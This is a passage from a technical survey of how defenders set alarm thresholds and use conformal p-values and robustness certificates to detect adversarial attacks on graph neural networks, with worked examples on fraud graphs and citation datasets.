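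Fraud in the training pool mainly hurts detection of relation camouflage, the hardest attack. When 10% of the Ethereum training and calibration pools was fraudulent, the TPR for relation camouflage fell from 80.5% to 39.0%, while the TPR for the other three attacks stayed at 100%. The same contamination made almost no difference on Reddit. Part of the loss on Ethereum probably comes from the threshold, because fraudulent accounts in the calibration set make low CB values look normal. The FPR fell from 4.6% to 2.7% in the same test, which fits that explanation. Fraud at its natural rate in the Ethereum data, 0.8% of the training pool, did no harm. But even with clean pools, the TPR of 80.5% was well below the 96.8% in the main benchmark. The main difference between the two setups is that the model in this test had trained on a smaller share of the legitimate accounts.

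## Setting the threshold and controlling false alarms

A score such as prox2 or CB only ranks nodes, so the defender still has to choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate (FPR). Defenders commonly set it using a quantile of observed scores, a fitted curve, or a conformal p-value. All three methods need scores from unattacked nodes.

### Quantiles and fitted curves

The simplest threshold is a quantile of the scores in a calibration set of nodes held out of training and believed to be unattacked. For a target FPR of 5%, the defender uses the 95th percentile, as *Feature-Context Consistency* does. This requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it flags too many unattacked nodes when the calibration set is small. With 20 scores, for example, the 95th percentile is usually the second highest. A new unattacked node exceeds it if its score is one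 of the top two among all 21, which happens 2/21, or about 9.5%, of the time if every rank is equally likely.

Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a normal distribution to the logarithms of prox1 and prox2. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log scores, the threshold is

$$\tau = \exp(\hat\mu + z_{1-\alpha}\,\hat\sigma),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target FPR and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.645 for 5%, 2.326 for 1%). A few dozen nodes are enough to estimate two parameters, and the curve gives a threshold even for targets so strict that no calibration node would exceed it. For those targets, though, the threshold depends entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

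Suppose 95% of unattacked nodes have log scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% have mixed neighbourhoods, like the papers that cite two fields equally, and their log scores have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A single normal curve fitted to all the scores has mean 0.15 and standard deviation 1.19.

| Target FPR | Threshold on the log score | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|
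| 5% | 2.12 | 5.7% |
| 1% | 2.93 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 3.84 | 1.0% |

The fit looks acceptable at 5%, but at 0.1% the detector raises ten times as many false alarms as intended, nearly all of them on nodes with mixed neighbourhoods. The threshold can also be too high. If a node's neighbours have almost identical outputs, its prox2 is close to zero and its log score is a large negative number. Many such nodes would inflate $\hat\sigma$ and raise the threshold, so the detector would miss attacks.

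Because either score can trigger a flag, a 5% target for each gives a combined FPR between 5% and 10%. Zhang and colleagues present the rule as an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the lemma's most powerful test requires knowing both the unattacked and the attacked distribution, and they fitted only the unattacked one. They also fitted it to training data. If this means the nodes whose labels trained the GCN, the thresholds are probably too low, because a model's outputs tend to be more confident and consistent around nodes it has learned from.

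### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value avoids the small-sample error of the plain quantile by counting the tested node as part of the sample. With calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the standard formula, as *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) gives it, is

$$p(v) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_i \ge s(v)\}|}{n+1}.$$

The detector flags $v$ if $p(v) \le \alpha$. If $v$ is unattacked and every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely, then $v$'s score is equally likely to have any rank. Without ties, the probability of a false alarm is therefore $\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor/(n+1)$, which never exceeds $\alpha$. With 20 calibration nodes and a 5% target, the detector flags only nodes that outscore all 20, which an unattacked node does 1/21 of the time, or about 4.8%.

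This guarantee holds for any score. A detector that scored nodes with random numbers would also have an FPR of at most 5%, but it would catch no more than 5% of attacked nodes.

The size of the calibration set also limits how low the target false alarm rate can be. With $n$ calibration nodes, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. With 199 nodes, no p-value can fall below 0.005, so a detector with a 0.1% target would never flag anything. That target needs at least 999 calibration nodes. Smoothed p-values, which use a random number to break ties, can fall below this limit, but the detector would then flag only a random selection of the nodes that outscore the whole calibration set.

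The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a defender usually has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the FPR varies between calibration sets when the scores are independent. It follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. With 199 calibration nodes and a 5% target, this is Beta(10, 190), which has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. About one defender in 15 would get an FPR above 7.5%.

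Larger calibration sets reduce this variation, but stricter targets need more nodes. Bates and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 nodes, a 10% target is very unlikely to produce an FPR above 12%, but a 1% target could quite possibly produce one above 1.5%. They also show how to raise the p-values to make them valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration points, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector catches fewer attacks.

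### A conformal detector for attacked graphs

*Conformalized Adversarial Attack Detection for Graph Neural Networks* by Ennadir, Alkhatib and colleagues (2023) applies conformal methods to attack detection. Their detector classifies whole graphs, such as molecules and proteins, instead of nodes. It assumes that the defender has a collection of unattacked graphs drawn independently from one distribution.

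The defender splits these graphs into a training set and a calibration set. They then make perturbed copies of training graphs that the victim model classifies correctly, and train a second GNN to tell the copies from the originals. Its output is the detection score. The defender doesn't train this GNN on the calibration graphs, so they can calculate a p-value for a new graph by comparing its score with the calibration graphs' scores. A badly chosen perturbation makes the detector miss more attacks but doesn't raise its false positive rate.

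Ennadir and colleagues first measured the false positive rate (FPR) on unattacked test graphs from four standard datasets. They then perturbed the graphs with random Gaussian noise, scaled by $\sigma = 0.5$ or $\sigma = 1$.

| | 5% target, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 5% target, $\sigma = 1$ | 10% target, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 10% target, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 4.3% | 3.2% | 8.1% | 11.3% |
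| MUTAG | 4.1% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| NCI1 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| D&D | 6.3% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 10.4% |

At the 5% target, false alarm rates range from 2.7% to 6.3%. The 6.3% rate is consistent with the theory, since the guarantee holds on average and D&D has only 1,178 graphs.

The p-value formula printed in the paper differs from the standard one, however. With $U$ a random number between 0 and 1, it is

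$$p = \frac{|\{i : s_i > s\}| + U\,|\{i : s_i = s\}|}{n+1}.$$

The numerator omits the tested graph, which the denominator counts. The standard smoothed version multiplies $U$ by one plus the number of ties. Without the added one, a graph that outscores the whole calibration set has a p-value of exactly 0, and the detector flags it however strict the target is. With 199 calibration graphs and a target of 0.1%, the actual FPR would be 1/200 = 0.5%, five times the target.

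At ordinary targets, the mistake has little effect on the false positive rate. Ennadir and colleagues flag a graph if $p < \alpha$. With 199 calibration graphs and a 5% target, this gives a rate of 10/200, the same as the standard formula. With 100 calibration graphs, the rate would be 5.9% instead of 5.0%. The excess is always less than $1/(n+1)$, so we can't tell from the measured rates whether the code contains the same mistake.

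They measured detection accuracy on equal numbers of unattacked and perturbed graphs from three of the datasets. Accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 96.1%. If the FPR was 5%, the two ends of this range correspond to true positive rates (TPRs) of about 71% and 97%. They report that larger perturbations are easier to detect, which is true in five of the six comparisons, but on D&D with a graph isomorphism network as the victim model, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 91.5% when $\sigma$ doubled.

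These figures are weak evidence about attacks, because the test perturbations were the same kind of random noise that the detector had trained on and weren't optimised to change a prediction. Adding Gaussian noise to an adjacency matrix also turns its 0s and 1s into fractions, and the paper doesn't mention rounding them back. If Ennadir and colleagues left the fractions in, a classifier could recognise a perturbed graph from those alone.

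The abstract describes the method as easy to adapt to node classification, but the conclusion leaves this adaptation to future work because nodes may violate the assumption of independent data.

### When nodes in one graph are exchangeable

Conformal p-values require exchangeable scores, meaning that the scores' joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but the data don't have to be independent, because some dependent scores are exchangeable too.

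Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2024), in *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, give three conditions for this to work for nodes: the graph must be fixed, the calibration nodes must be a random sample from the same pool as the test nodes, and renumbering the nodes must only reorder the model's outputs, as is true of almost all GNNs. The proof in *HeAD-CP* (2026) shows why these conditions are enough. Once the graph, model and scores are fixed, the only randomness left is in the split between calibration and test nodes, so each node is equally likely to be the one tested.

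Both papers concern prediction sets, which are sets of labels designed to contain the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The same argument applies to detection scores. If we draw 200 unattacked nodes at random and pick one of them at random as the test node, its prox2 is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. This holds even though neighbours may have similar scores because they share neighbours.

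Real calibration sets are rarely random samples. A bank calibrates on accounts it has had time to verify, and these tend to be older and have more trading partners than a typical account. The waiting period that Bayram and Cordy suggest for CB-RBM has this effect because it excludes week-old accounts. New honest accounts could then have an FPR far above the target, even if the p-values are calculated correctly.

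For edge detectors, the edges must be exchangeable instead. *Anomalous Edge Detection in Edge Exchangeable Social Network Models* (2021) proves that under this condition a conformal test keeps the FPR below a chosen level. The score must be designed carefully because graph structure makes edge scores depend on each other in complicated ways, as *Conformal link prediction for false discovery rate control* (2023) points out. For example, a link predictor trained on the calibration edges but not on the tested edge would probably rate the calibration edges as more plausible, and the detector would then flag too many genuine edges.

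### Attacked calibration nodes and changing graphs

An attack on one node can change the scores of nodes the attacker did not target. When the holder of account $v$ pays $c$ and $d$, the model's output for $b$ also changes, because $b$ is two steps from them. If $b$ is in the calibration set, its new score affects the threshold for every node. If $b$ is a test node, the detector may flag it. That flag is correct under the null hypothesis used here, because the attacker altered edges that $b$'s prediction depends on, but an experiment that counts only $v$ as attacked will record it as a false positive.

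Attacked nodes with high scores in the calibration set raise the threshold, so the detector misses more attacks, as probably happened with the fraud in CB-RBM's calibration set. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proves that false alarms stay under control in realistic, non-adversarial settings, but an attacker can choose the contamination. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that this control can fail if the contamination is adversarial, if the contaminating points have low scores, or if they also enter the data used to train the score.

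With 199 calibration nodes and a 5% target, a node triggers an alarm if its score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score. The table shows how an attacker could affect this rule.

| Change to the calibration set | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten of the nodes get extremely high scores | The detector flags only nodes with equally extreme scores |
| 100 of the 199 are the attacker's own low-scoring nodes | FPR rises to 10% |
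| The 20 highest scores become low | FPR rises to 15% |

The first change hides an attack, while the other two cause so many false alarms that the attack is hard to find among them. The third needs far fewer nodes than the second because it removes exactly the scores that set the threshold.

Deleting suspicious calibration nodes without checking them is also risky, since some unattacked nodes naturally have high scores. If all the calibration nodes were clean and the defender deleted the top 5%, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate would actually produce a rate of almost 10%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection* instead proposes having a person label a limited number of the most suspicious points and removing only the confirmed outliers.

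Zargarbashi and Bojchevski show that when a graph grows, new nodes change the scores of existing ones through message passing, so earlier calibration scores are no longer comparable with new scores. They recompute the calibration scores and the threshold on the current graph, which restores the guarantee if every node was equally likely to arrive at any time. They also give a weighted version that assumes exchangeable edges instead, because graphs where nodes arrive that way are either empty or dense, and real networks are usually sparse.

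Neither version corrects for real drift, in which later accounts behave differently from earlier ones. Recalibrating on recent unattacked accounts can help, as it did for CB-RBM. However, recomputing the calibration scores on the current graph exposes the calibration nodes to whatever an attacker has added since, while keeping the old scores leaves them out of date. As a compromise, the defender could recompute the scores but exclude calibration nodes whose neighbourhoods have changed suddenly. This would bias the sample towards quiet accounts, so the defender would have to apply the same filter to test nodes and handle the excluded ones separately.

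Changing edges can break conformal guarantees for nodes. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) lowered the coverage of prediction sets this way, even though the calibration and test nodes were exchangeable before the attack. Among defences for conformal prediction, *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) treats evasion of the test point separately from poisoning of the calibration set, and *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) covers worst-case poisoning of both training and calibration data. These defences protect coverage, so a defender would have to derive the corresponding bounds for false alarms. There seems to be no published test of a conformal detector on attacked nodes.

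### Separate thresholds for different nodes

An overall false positive rate (FPR) of 5% can hide large differences between groups. If 90% of unattacked nodes have uniform neighbourhoods and an FPR of 1%, and the other 10% have mixed neighbourhoods and an FPR of 41%, the overall rate is 5%. A node in the second group, such as an honest currency exchange, would be falsely flagged about two times in five.

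The defender can reduce this problem by dividing nodes into groups, for example by number of neighbours or predicted class, and comparing each node only with calibration nodes in its own group. If the scores are exchangeable within each group, the guarantee holds for every group. But each group needs its own calibration set. A 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 calibration nodes per group, and a 0.1% target requires almost 10,000 across ten groups.

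Attackers can influence which group a victim falls into. Adding edges gives the victim more neighbours, and a successful attack changes its predicted class. This can affect detection, though it doesn't raise the FPR, which is measured only on unattacked nodes. Suppose an attack raises a paper's prox2 to 0.9 and moves it from a class where scores above 0.5 are rare to one where they are common. A single threshold for all nodes might have caught the attack, but the threshold for the new class may not. Grouping nodes by something the attacker can't change, such as an account's age, avoids this problem.

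Newer methods replace fixed groups with weights. *GRAPHLCP* (2026) reports a strong correlation between the coverage of a node's prediction set and the share of its neighbours with the same label. It therefore gives more weight to calibration nodes that are close to the test node in the graph and in the GNN's embeddings. A detector could use the same idea to compare the currency exchange mainly with other accounts that connect separate groups of customers. But an attacker who controls a node's edges can also partly control which calibration nodes count as close.

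Giannakis (2026), in *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs*, tested seven node datasets and seven edge datasets and found that similar overall coverage can hide large differences in reliability between parts of a graph. His method updates the threshold after each prediction according to whether the prediction set contained the true label, and shares this feedback among similar nodes. Its overall guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, which makes it attractive for a graph that drifts. For attack detection, though, the feedback would have to show whether each node was attacked, and a bank, for example, may not learn that for months, if at all.

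*CRC-SGAD* (2025) sets thresholds for detecting anomalous nodes when the defender has labelled examples. It uses conformal risk control, which chooses a threshold that keeps an expected loss below a stated limit. A defender with labelled attacks could use this approach to limit missed attacks as well as false alarms, but only if future attacks were exchangeable with the labelled ones, which they would not be if the attacker changed methods.

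### Why most alarms can be false

Even a perfectly controlled FPR leaves open how many alarms are correct. That also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of nodes is attacked, the precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose that 0.7% of the wallets are attacked in a graph the size of the Ethereum dataset, which has 153,000 wallets and about the same share labelled as phishing. On simulated relation camouflage in the Ethereum graph, CB-RBM had a TPR of 96.8% at a nominal FPR of 5%.

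| | Wallets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1,071 | 1,037 |
| Unattacked | 151,929 | 7,596 |
| Total | 153,000 | 8,633 |

Only 12% of the alarms are correct, so an investigator would clear seven innocent wallets for every guilty one. The alarms are still useful, because a flagged wallet is about 17 times as likely to be attacked as a randomly chosen one. However, the calculation overestimates the detector's performance, because it uses the TPR for simulated newcomers, and CB-RBM did much worse on the real phishing wallets with their existing neighbours.

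On a balanced test set like the one Ennadir and colleagues used, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of 95%. Detector papers rarely use the proportion of attacked nodes an operator would face, so high benchmark precision may come mostly from the composition of the test set.

Raising the TPR to 100% would increase precision only from 12.0% to 12.4%. Lowering the FPR helps much more. If the TPR stayed the same, about half the alarms would be correct at an FPR of 0.7%, and about nine in ten at 0.08%. In practice, a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacked nodes, so judging a detector for a large graph requires knowing its TPR at an FPR well below 5%.

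### Controlling false discoveries

A defender who tests every node can aim directly at the share of alarms that are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this share, counted as zero if there are no alarms. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\alpha}{m},$$

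and flags the $k$ nodes with the smallest p-values. Here $\alpha$ is the target FDR. The cut-off adapts to the data, becoming less strict when many nodes have small p-values.

Conformal p-values complicate control of the false discovery rate (FDR) because they all depend on the same calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the calibration scores determine how every test score converts into a p-value. If the calibration scores happen to be unusually low, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the FDR at or below $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of tested points that are unattacked. Their proof assumes that the unattacked test points are independent of each other and of the calibration data, so it doesn't directly cover neighbouring nodes in one graph.

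The dependence does invalidate some other procedures, such as Fisher's method, which tests a set of nodes at once by adding up the logarithms of their p-values. Bates and colleagues show that if the test set is three times the size of the calibration set, and both are large, a nominal 5% error rate becomes 20.5%. A defender who pools weak evidence across many nodes therefore needs the corrected version from Bates and colleagues.

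The resolution limit is a more serious obstacle for large graphs. Suppose the defender tests all 153,000 wallets with a target FDR of 10%. With 199 calibration nodes, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so the procedure can flag wallets only if it flags at least 7,650. In the example, only 1,071 wallets are attacked, and about 760 of the others would outscore the whole calibration set by chance. These are too few, so the procedure would flag nothing, however obvious the attacks were. With 15,000 calibration nodes, the minimum falls to 102 wallets, a realistic number for a large phishing campaign.

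A single victim node would need a p-value of at most 0.1/153,000, which would require more than 1.5 million calibration nodes, ten times as many nodes as the graph contains. A defender worried about such an attack would do better to choose the most important accounts in advance and test just those. Testing 100 accounts at the same target FDR would require only 999 calibration nodes.

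## Using robustness certificates to check an observed prediction

A statistical threshold limits how often the detector flags unattacked nodes, but it does not guarantee that the detector catches an attack. A robustness certificate can provide that guarantee for attacks within a stated budget, though the defender then loses direct control of the false positive rate (FPR). The certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters a given prediction. Researchers normally compute it on a clean graph to show that future attacks would fail. A defender who has only the observed graph can compute it on that graph instead, to check whether an earlier attack within the budget could have changed the prediction.

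### Reasoning back to the clean graph

Let $f$ be a trained classifier with fixed weights, $G$ the clean graph and $G'$ the observed graph. Write $B(G')$ for the set of all graphs within the budget of $G'$, including $G'$ itself. A certificate for node $v$ on the observed graph means that

$$f(H)_v = f(G')_v \quad \text{for every } H \in B(G').$$

The defender doesn't know the clean graph $G$. But if $G$ is in $B(G')$, the equation applies to it, so $f(G)_v = f(G')_v$. In that case, if there was an attack, it didn't change the label the model predicts for $v$.

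Suppose that an evasion attack within the budget changed the label of $v$. Then $B(G')$ contains $G$, on which $v$ has a different label, so no valid certificate for $v$ can exist. A defender who flags every uncertified prediction therefore misses no successful evasion attack within the budget. This holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the alarm rule. Li and Wang (2025) likewise note in *AGNNCert* that no adaptive attack within their certified budget can succeed.

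The alarm rule follows from the definition of a certificate. The papers discussed below present certificates as defences, but their results also give an idea of the rule's false positive rate, because the rule flags every unattacked node that the defender can't certify.

In the payment example, the holder of account $v$ can add payments but can't delete past ones, so the defender only has to consider deleting edges from the observed graph. After the payments to $c$ and $d$, the label is "ordinary", and deleting both payments restores "suspicious", so a defender with a budget of two correctly flags $v$. The same defender would also have flagged $v$ before the attack, when deleting either edge would have left the label "suspicious" but deleting both would have left an even split.

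A better proof method couldn't have prevented this false alarm. If some graph $H$ within the budget gives $v$ a different label, then $H$ could be the clean graph and the observed graph an attacked version of it. A rule that didn't flag $v$ would miss that attack. Any rule that relies only on the budget and misses no such attack must therefore flag every node whose label can change within the budget. An exact method flags only those nodes, while an approximate method also flags some nodes whose label can't change because it fails to prove that it can't.

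The defender doesn't have to choose one budget in advance. If a successful attack made $k$ changes, undoing them would restore the old label, so the observed prediction can't be certified against $k$ changes. A prediction certified against 10 changes could therefore be the result of a successful attack only if the attacker made at least 11. If the defender reports this minimum for each prediction, an investigator can see how large a successful attack would have had to be.

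### When the argument applies

The certified set around the observed graph must contain the clean graph. Returning to the clean graph means deleting the edges the attacker added and adding back those the attacker deleted, so the limits on additions and deletions swap. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses separate limits, $r_a$ for added edges and $r_d$ for deleted ones. If the attacker could have added up to four edges and deleted up to one, the defender needs $r_d = 4$ and $r_a = 1$.

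| What the attacker may have done | What the certificate must cover |
|---|---|
| Added up to four edges and deleted up to one | Deleting up to four edges and adding up to one |
| Only added edges | Only deleting edges |
| Injected up to three nodes | Deleting up to three nodes |
| Flipped up to 12 binary features | Flipping up to 12 binary features |

A budget that depends on the clean graph causes a further problem. Nettack's usual budget is the victim's number of neighbours before the attack plus two, but the defender sees only the number after it. A node with two observed neighbours might have had a hundred before the attacker deleted them all and added two new ones. The problem is milder if the attacker can only add edges, because a node with $D$ observed neighbours can then have gained at most $D/2 + 1$ of them within that budget.

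The model must also be the same for both graphs, so the argument covers evasion but not poisoning.

A certificate shows that no attack within the budget altered the node's label, but not that nobody manipulated the node. An attacker may have tried and failed to change the label, or may have changed only the model's confidence, as in the attack by Dang and colleagues. Such nodes still count as attacked, so the rule can miss some attacked nodes even though it catches every label change within the budget.

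A certified label can also be wrong. If the model misclassifies a statistics paper because nearly all its citations are to biology, the wrong label may stay the same under any change to the graph within the attack budget. The certificate then proves that no such change caused the error.

Finally, an attacker can cause alarms without changing any labels, by moving nodes closer to the point where their labels would flip. Suppose that a node's label is the same on every graph within $2B$ changes of the clean graph. After an attack of $B$ changes, every graph within $B$ changes of the observed one is still within $2B$ changes of the clean one, so an exact method can still certify the node for $B$ changes. With such a method, the attacker can therefore cause these alarms only at nodes whose labels differ on some graph within $2B$ changes of the clean one.

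### Convex relaxation for changed features

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, certify predictions against changes to binary features. The attacker may flip at most $Q$ entries in total, and at most $q$ at any one node, within the part of the graph that affects the prediction. For the predicted class $y^*$ and another class $y$, the worst-case margin is

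$$m(y^*, y) = \min_{\tilde X}\big[f(\tilde X)_{y^*} - f(\tilde X)_y\big],$$

where $f$ gives the node's logits and $\tilde X$ ranges over all permitted feature matrices. If the margin is positive for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

Computing this minimum exactly is hard because the features are binary and the ReLU makes the problem non-convex. Zügner and Günnemann instead minimise over a larger set, in which features can take fractional values and each ReLU's output can lie anywhere in a triangle above the true function. If a ReLU's input can range from −1 to 3, for example, an input of 0 should give an output of 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.75. Because the larger set contains every real possibility, its minimum is never higher than the true one. A positive result is therefore a valid proof, but a negative result may be due only to the relaxation.

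The method takes little compute because it doesn't have to solve the relaxed problem fully. Any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a lower bound on the margin, and using a default solution takes roughly as much compute as running the GNN once per class. Using the default solution instead of optimising the dual lowers the largest certifiable $Q$ by 0.54 changes on average on Cora-ML and by 2.3 on Pubmed.

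The next table gives the share of nodes that remain uncertified at $Q = 12$. If nobody has attacked the graph, this share is the rule's false positive rate.

| | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 46% | 9% |
| Citeseer | 83% | 24% |
| Pubmed | 85% | 37% |

Robust training adds a penalty whenever the bound on a node's worst-case margin is too small. The penalty also applies to unlabelled nodes, but requires a smaller margin for them so that the model doesn't become overconfident about labels that may be wrong. Accuracy on unlabelled nodes stayed the same or rose by a percentage point. But the defender has to retrain the classifier, and avoiding that is usually one of the advantages of detection.

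The figures include the labelled training nodes, which were easier to certify, so the rates for new predictions would be somewhat higher. The Pubmed result also assumes a more restricted attacker. The limit $q$ was set to 1% of the number of features, which allows five changes per node on Pubmed, so an attacker would have to spread 12 changes over at least three nodes.

For some uncertified nodes, Zügner and Günnemann proved that the label isn't robust by constructing a permitted change that flips it in the real GNN. With standard training at $Q = 12$, they did this for about a quarter of the nodes on Cora-ML and two thirds on Citeseer. Even an exact certification method would still raise those false alarms. Most of the false alarms on Citeseer therefore come from the model's fragility, which robust training can reduce.

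Certifiable nodes tend to have uniform neighbourhoods. On Cora-ML, almost every node with a certificate for 50 or more changes had the same predicted class as at least 80% of its two-step neighbourhood. The rule is therefore likely to flag many of the unperturbed bridge nodes that cause false alarms for prox2 and DETECTA.

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) reports tighter bounds and faster computation for the same kind of attack. Neither method covers changed edges. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) presents the first GNN certificate for changes to the graph's structure, with limits on how many changes are allowed per node and across the whole graph.

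### Randomized smoothing and its failure probability

Randomized smoothing can certify any GNN because it uses only the model's outputs. The defender makes many noisy copies of the observed graph, runs the base classifier $f$ on each, and takes the most common label. For a random change $\phi$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(G')_v = \arg\max_y \Pr\big(f(\phi(G'))_v = y\big).$$

The noise makes nearby graphs hard to tell apart. If the base classifier predicts a label often enough on noisy copies of one graph, that label must also be the most common prediction on noisy copies of any graph that differs by only a few edges. The certificate calculates the required frequency, assuming the worst possible base classifier.

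Bojchevski and colleagues make noisy copies of a graph by deleting each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and adding each missing edge with probability $p_+$. If the attacker added one edge, it survives in 40% of the observed graph's noisy copies when $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.0001$. In the worst case, the classifier predicts the observed label on all of those copies only because of the edge. For the label to also be the majority prediction on the clean graph, whose noisy copies almost never contain the edge, the classifier must predict it on more than half of the other 60%. It must therefore predict the label on about 70% of all the noisy copies of the observed graph.

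If the attacker may instead have deleted one edge, the classifier must assign the label to about 83% of the noisy copies of the observed graph for the prediction to be certified. The missing edge would be present in 40% of the noisy copies of the clean graph, and in the worst case the classifier assigns the label to none of those. With this noise, the defender can therefore certify more predictions against one added edge than against one deleted edge.

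Earlier methods flipped every entry of the adjacency matrix with the same probability, which works badly for graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a flip probability of 1% adds about 28 random edges per node to Cora-ML, where nodes have about six on average. The certificate is also weak at that noise level, because an edge added by the attacker would remain in 99% of the copies. The classifier would need to predict the same label on 99.5% of them for the label to be safe against a single addition. Using separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges lets the defender delete many edges without adding many false ones.

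The defender can only estimate how often each label wins. Bojchevski and colleagues use a lower confidence bound, which makes the certificate valid with probability $1 - \alpha$. The alarm rule then misses at most a share $\alpha$ of successful attacks on average, rather than none. If $\alpha$ is 1% and there are 1,071 successful attacks, the defender should expect to miss no more than about 11. This limit requires fresh noise drawn after the graph is fixed, because an attacker who knew the noise in advance could search for a graph on which the estimate is too high.

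Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, report that a smoothed GCN has a certified accuracy of 0.49 on Cora when the attacker can add or delete up to 15 edges. Certified accuracy counts only nodes that are both certified and correctly classified. Some certified nodes may be misclassified, so at least 49% of nodes are certified, and the alarm rule would flag at most 51% of nodes on the clean graph.

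The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$. If a bank keeps using the original model $f$ for its decisions, a certificate for $g$ doesn't show that $f$ gave the same label before the attack. To rely on the certificate, the bank would have to replace $f$ with $g$.

### Voting over subgraphs

AGNNCert also replaces the classifier with a vote, but it involves no randomness, so its certificates have no failure probability. It uses a hash function to assign each edge to one of $T$ subgraphs, all of which contain every node and its features. The GNN predicts the label of $v$ in each subgraph, and AGNNCert outputs the label with the most votes.

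Suppose there are 60 subgraphs, and "ordinary" gets 41 votes, "suspicious" gets 15 and a third label gets four. An attacker who changes a vote from "ordinary" to "suspicious" reduces the lead by two. After 12 changed votes the count is 29 to 27, and "ordinary" still wins. After 13 it is 28 to 28. AGNNCert gives ties to the class with the smaller index, so the result survives 13 changes if that class is "ordinary" and 12 otherwise. If $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the vote counts of the winner $a$ and runner-up $b$, the general rule is

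$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - \mathbb{1}[a > b]}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a > b]$ is 1 if the winner has the larger index and 0 otherwise.

Li and Wang offer two ways to divide the graph into subgraphs, and the changes a certificate covers depend on which one is used. The edge-centric version puts each edge in exactly one subgraph, so adding or deleting an edge changes at most one vote. An injected node can change at most one vote per edge, because it can't influence other nodes in a subgraph where it has no edges. A certificate for 12 changed votes therefore covers 12 changed edges, or two injected nodes with six edges each.

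The node-centric version treats each edge as two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. An injected node can then influence $v$ in only one subgraph, however many edges it has, so a prediction that tolerates 12 changed votes also tolerates 12 injected nodes. A changed edge still affects at most one vote for any given $v$. This version suits injection attacks such as TDGIA.

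Both versions also cover feature changes. Changing a node's features can alter at most one vote per edge of that node in the edge-centric version, and at most one vote in the node-centric version. However, the proof only works for changes to nodes other than $v$, because $v$'s own features appear in every subgraph and changing them could alter every vote. The guarantee therefore does not cover a launderer who can edit their own account record.

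With a GCN as the base model, AGNNCert's accuracy without an attack was within about five percentage points of the normal GCN's on four node datasets. On Cora-ML, testing took about 7.4 seconds, compared with 0.01 for the GCN and 1,658 for a smoothing method designed for injected nodes. Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% with 200 changes, which would mean the alarm rule flags at most 30% of clean nodes. The 70% figure can't apply to every dataset, because the voting classifier's accuracy on Citeseer was about 65% without an attack.

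A certificate's size, such as 200 changes rather than 15, partly reflects how little the vote depends on edges. The prediction can withstand 200 changed votes only if there are at least 400 subgraphs. A Cora-ML paper with six neighbours has an edge in at most six of them, so in at least 394 the GNN classifies the paper from the paper's own features alone. A classifier that ignored edges would have a certificate against any number of edge changes.

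This does little harm on citation datasets because a paper's words are good evidence of its topic. Account $v$ in the payment example has a neutral record, so almost all its votes would come from subgraphs with no useful information. The defender could get a certificate for $v$, but the certified label would hardly depend on whom the account pays, and those payments are the reason for using a GNN. Li and Wang also found that using more subgraphs increases the certified budget but lowers accuracy.

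*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) extends the voting idea to poisoning attacks, which occur before training. Its method, PGNNCert, divides the training data into parts and trains a separate classifier on each. An added edge can affect the weights of only one classifier, so the defender counts changed classifiers instead of changed predictions. The same backward argument then applies to poisoning, provided that training on identical data always gives identical weights.

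### Exact verification by constraint solving

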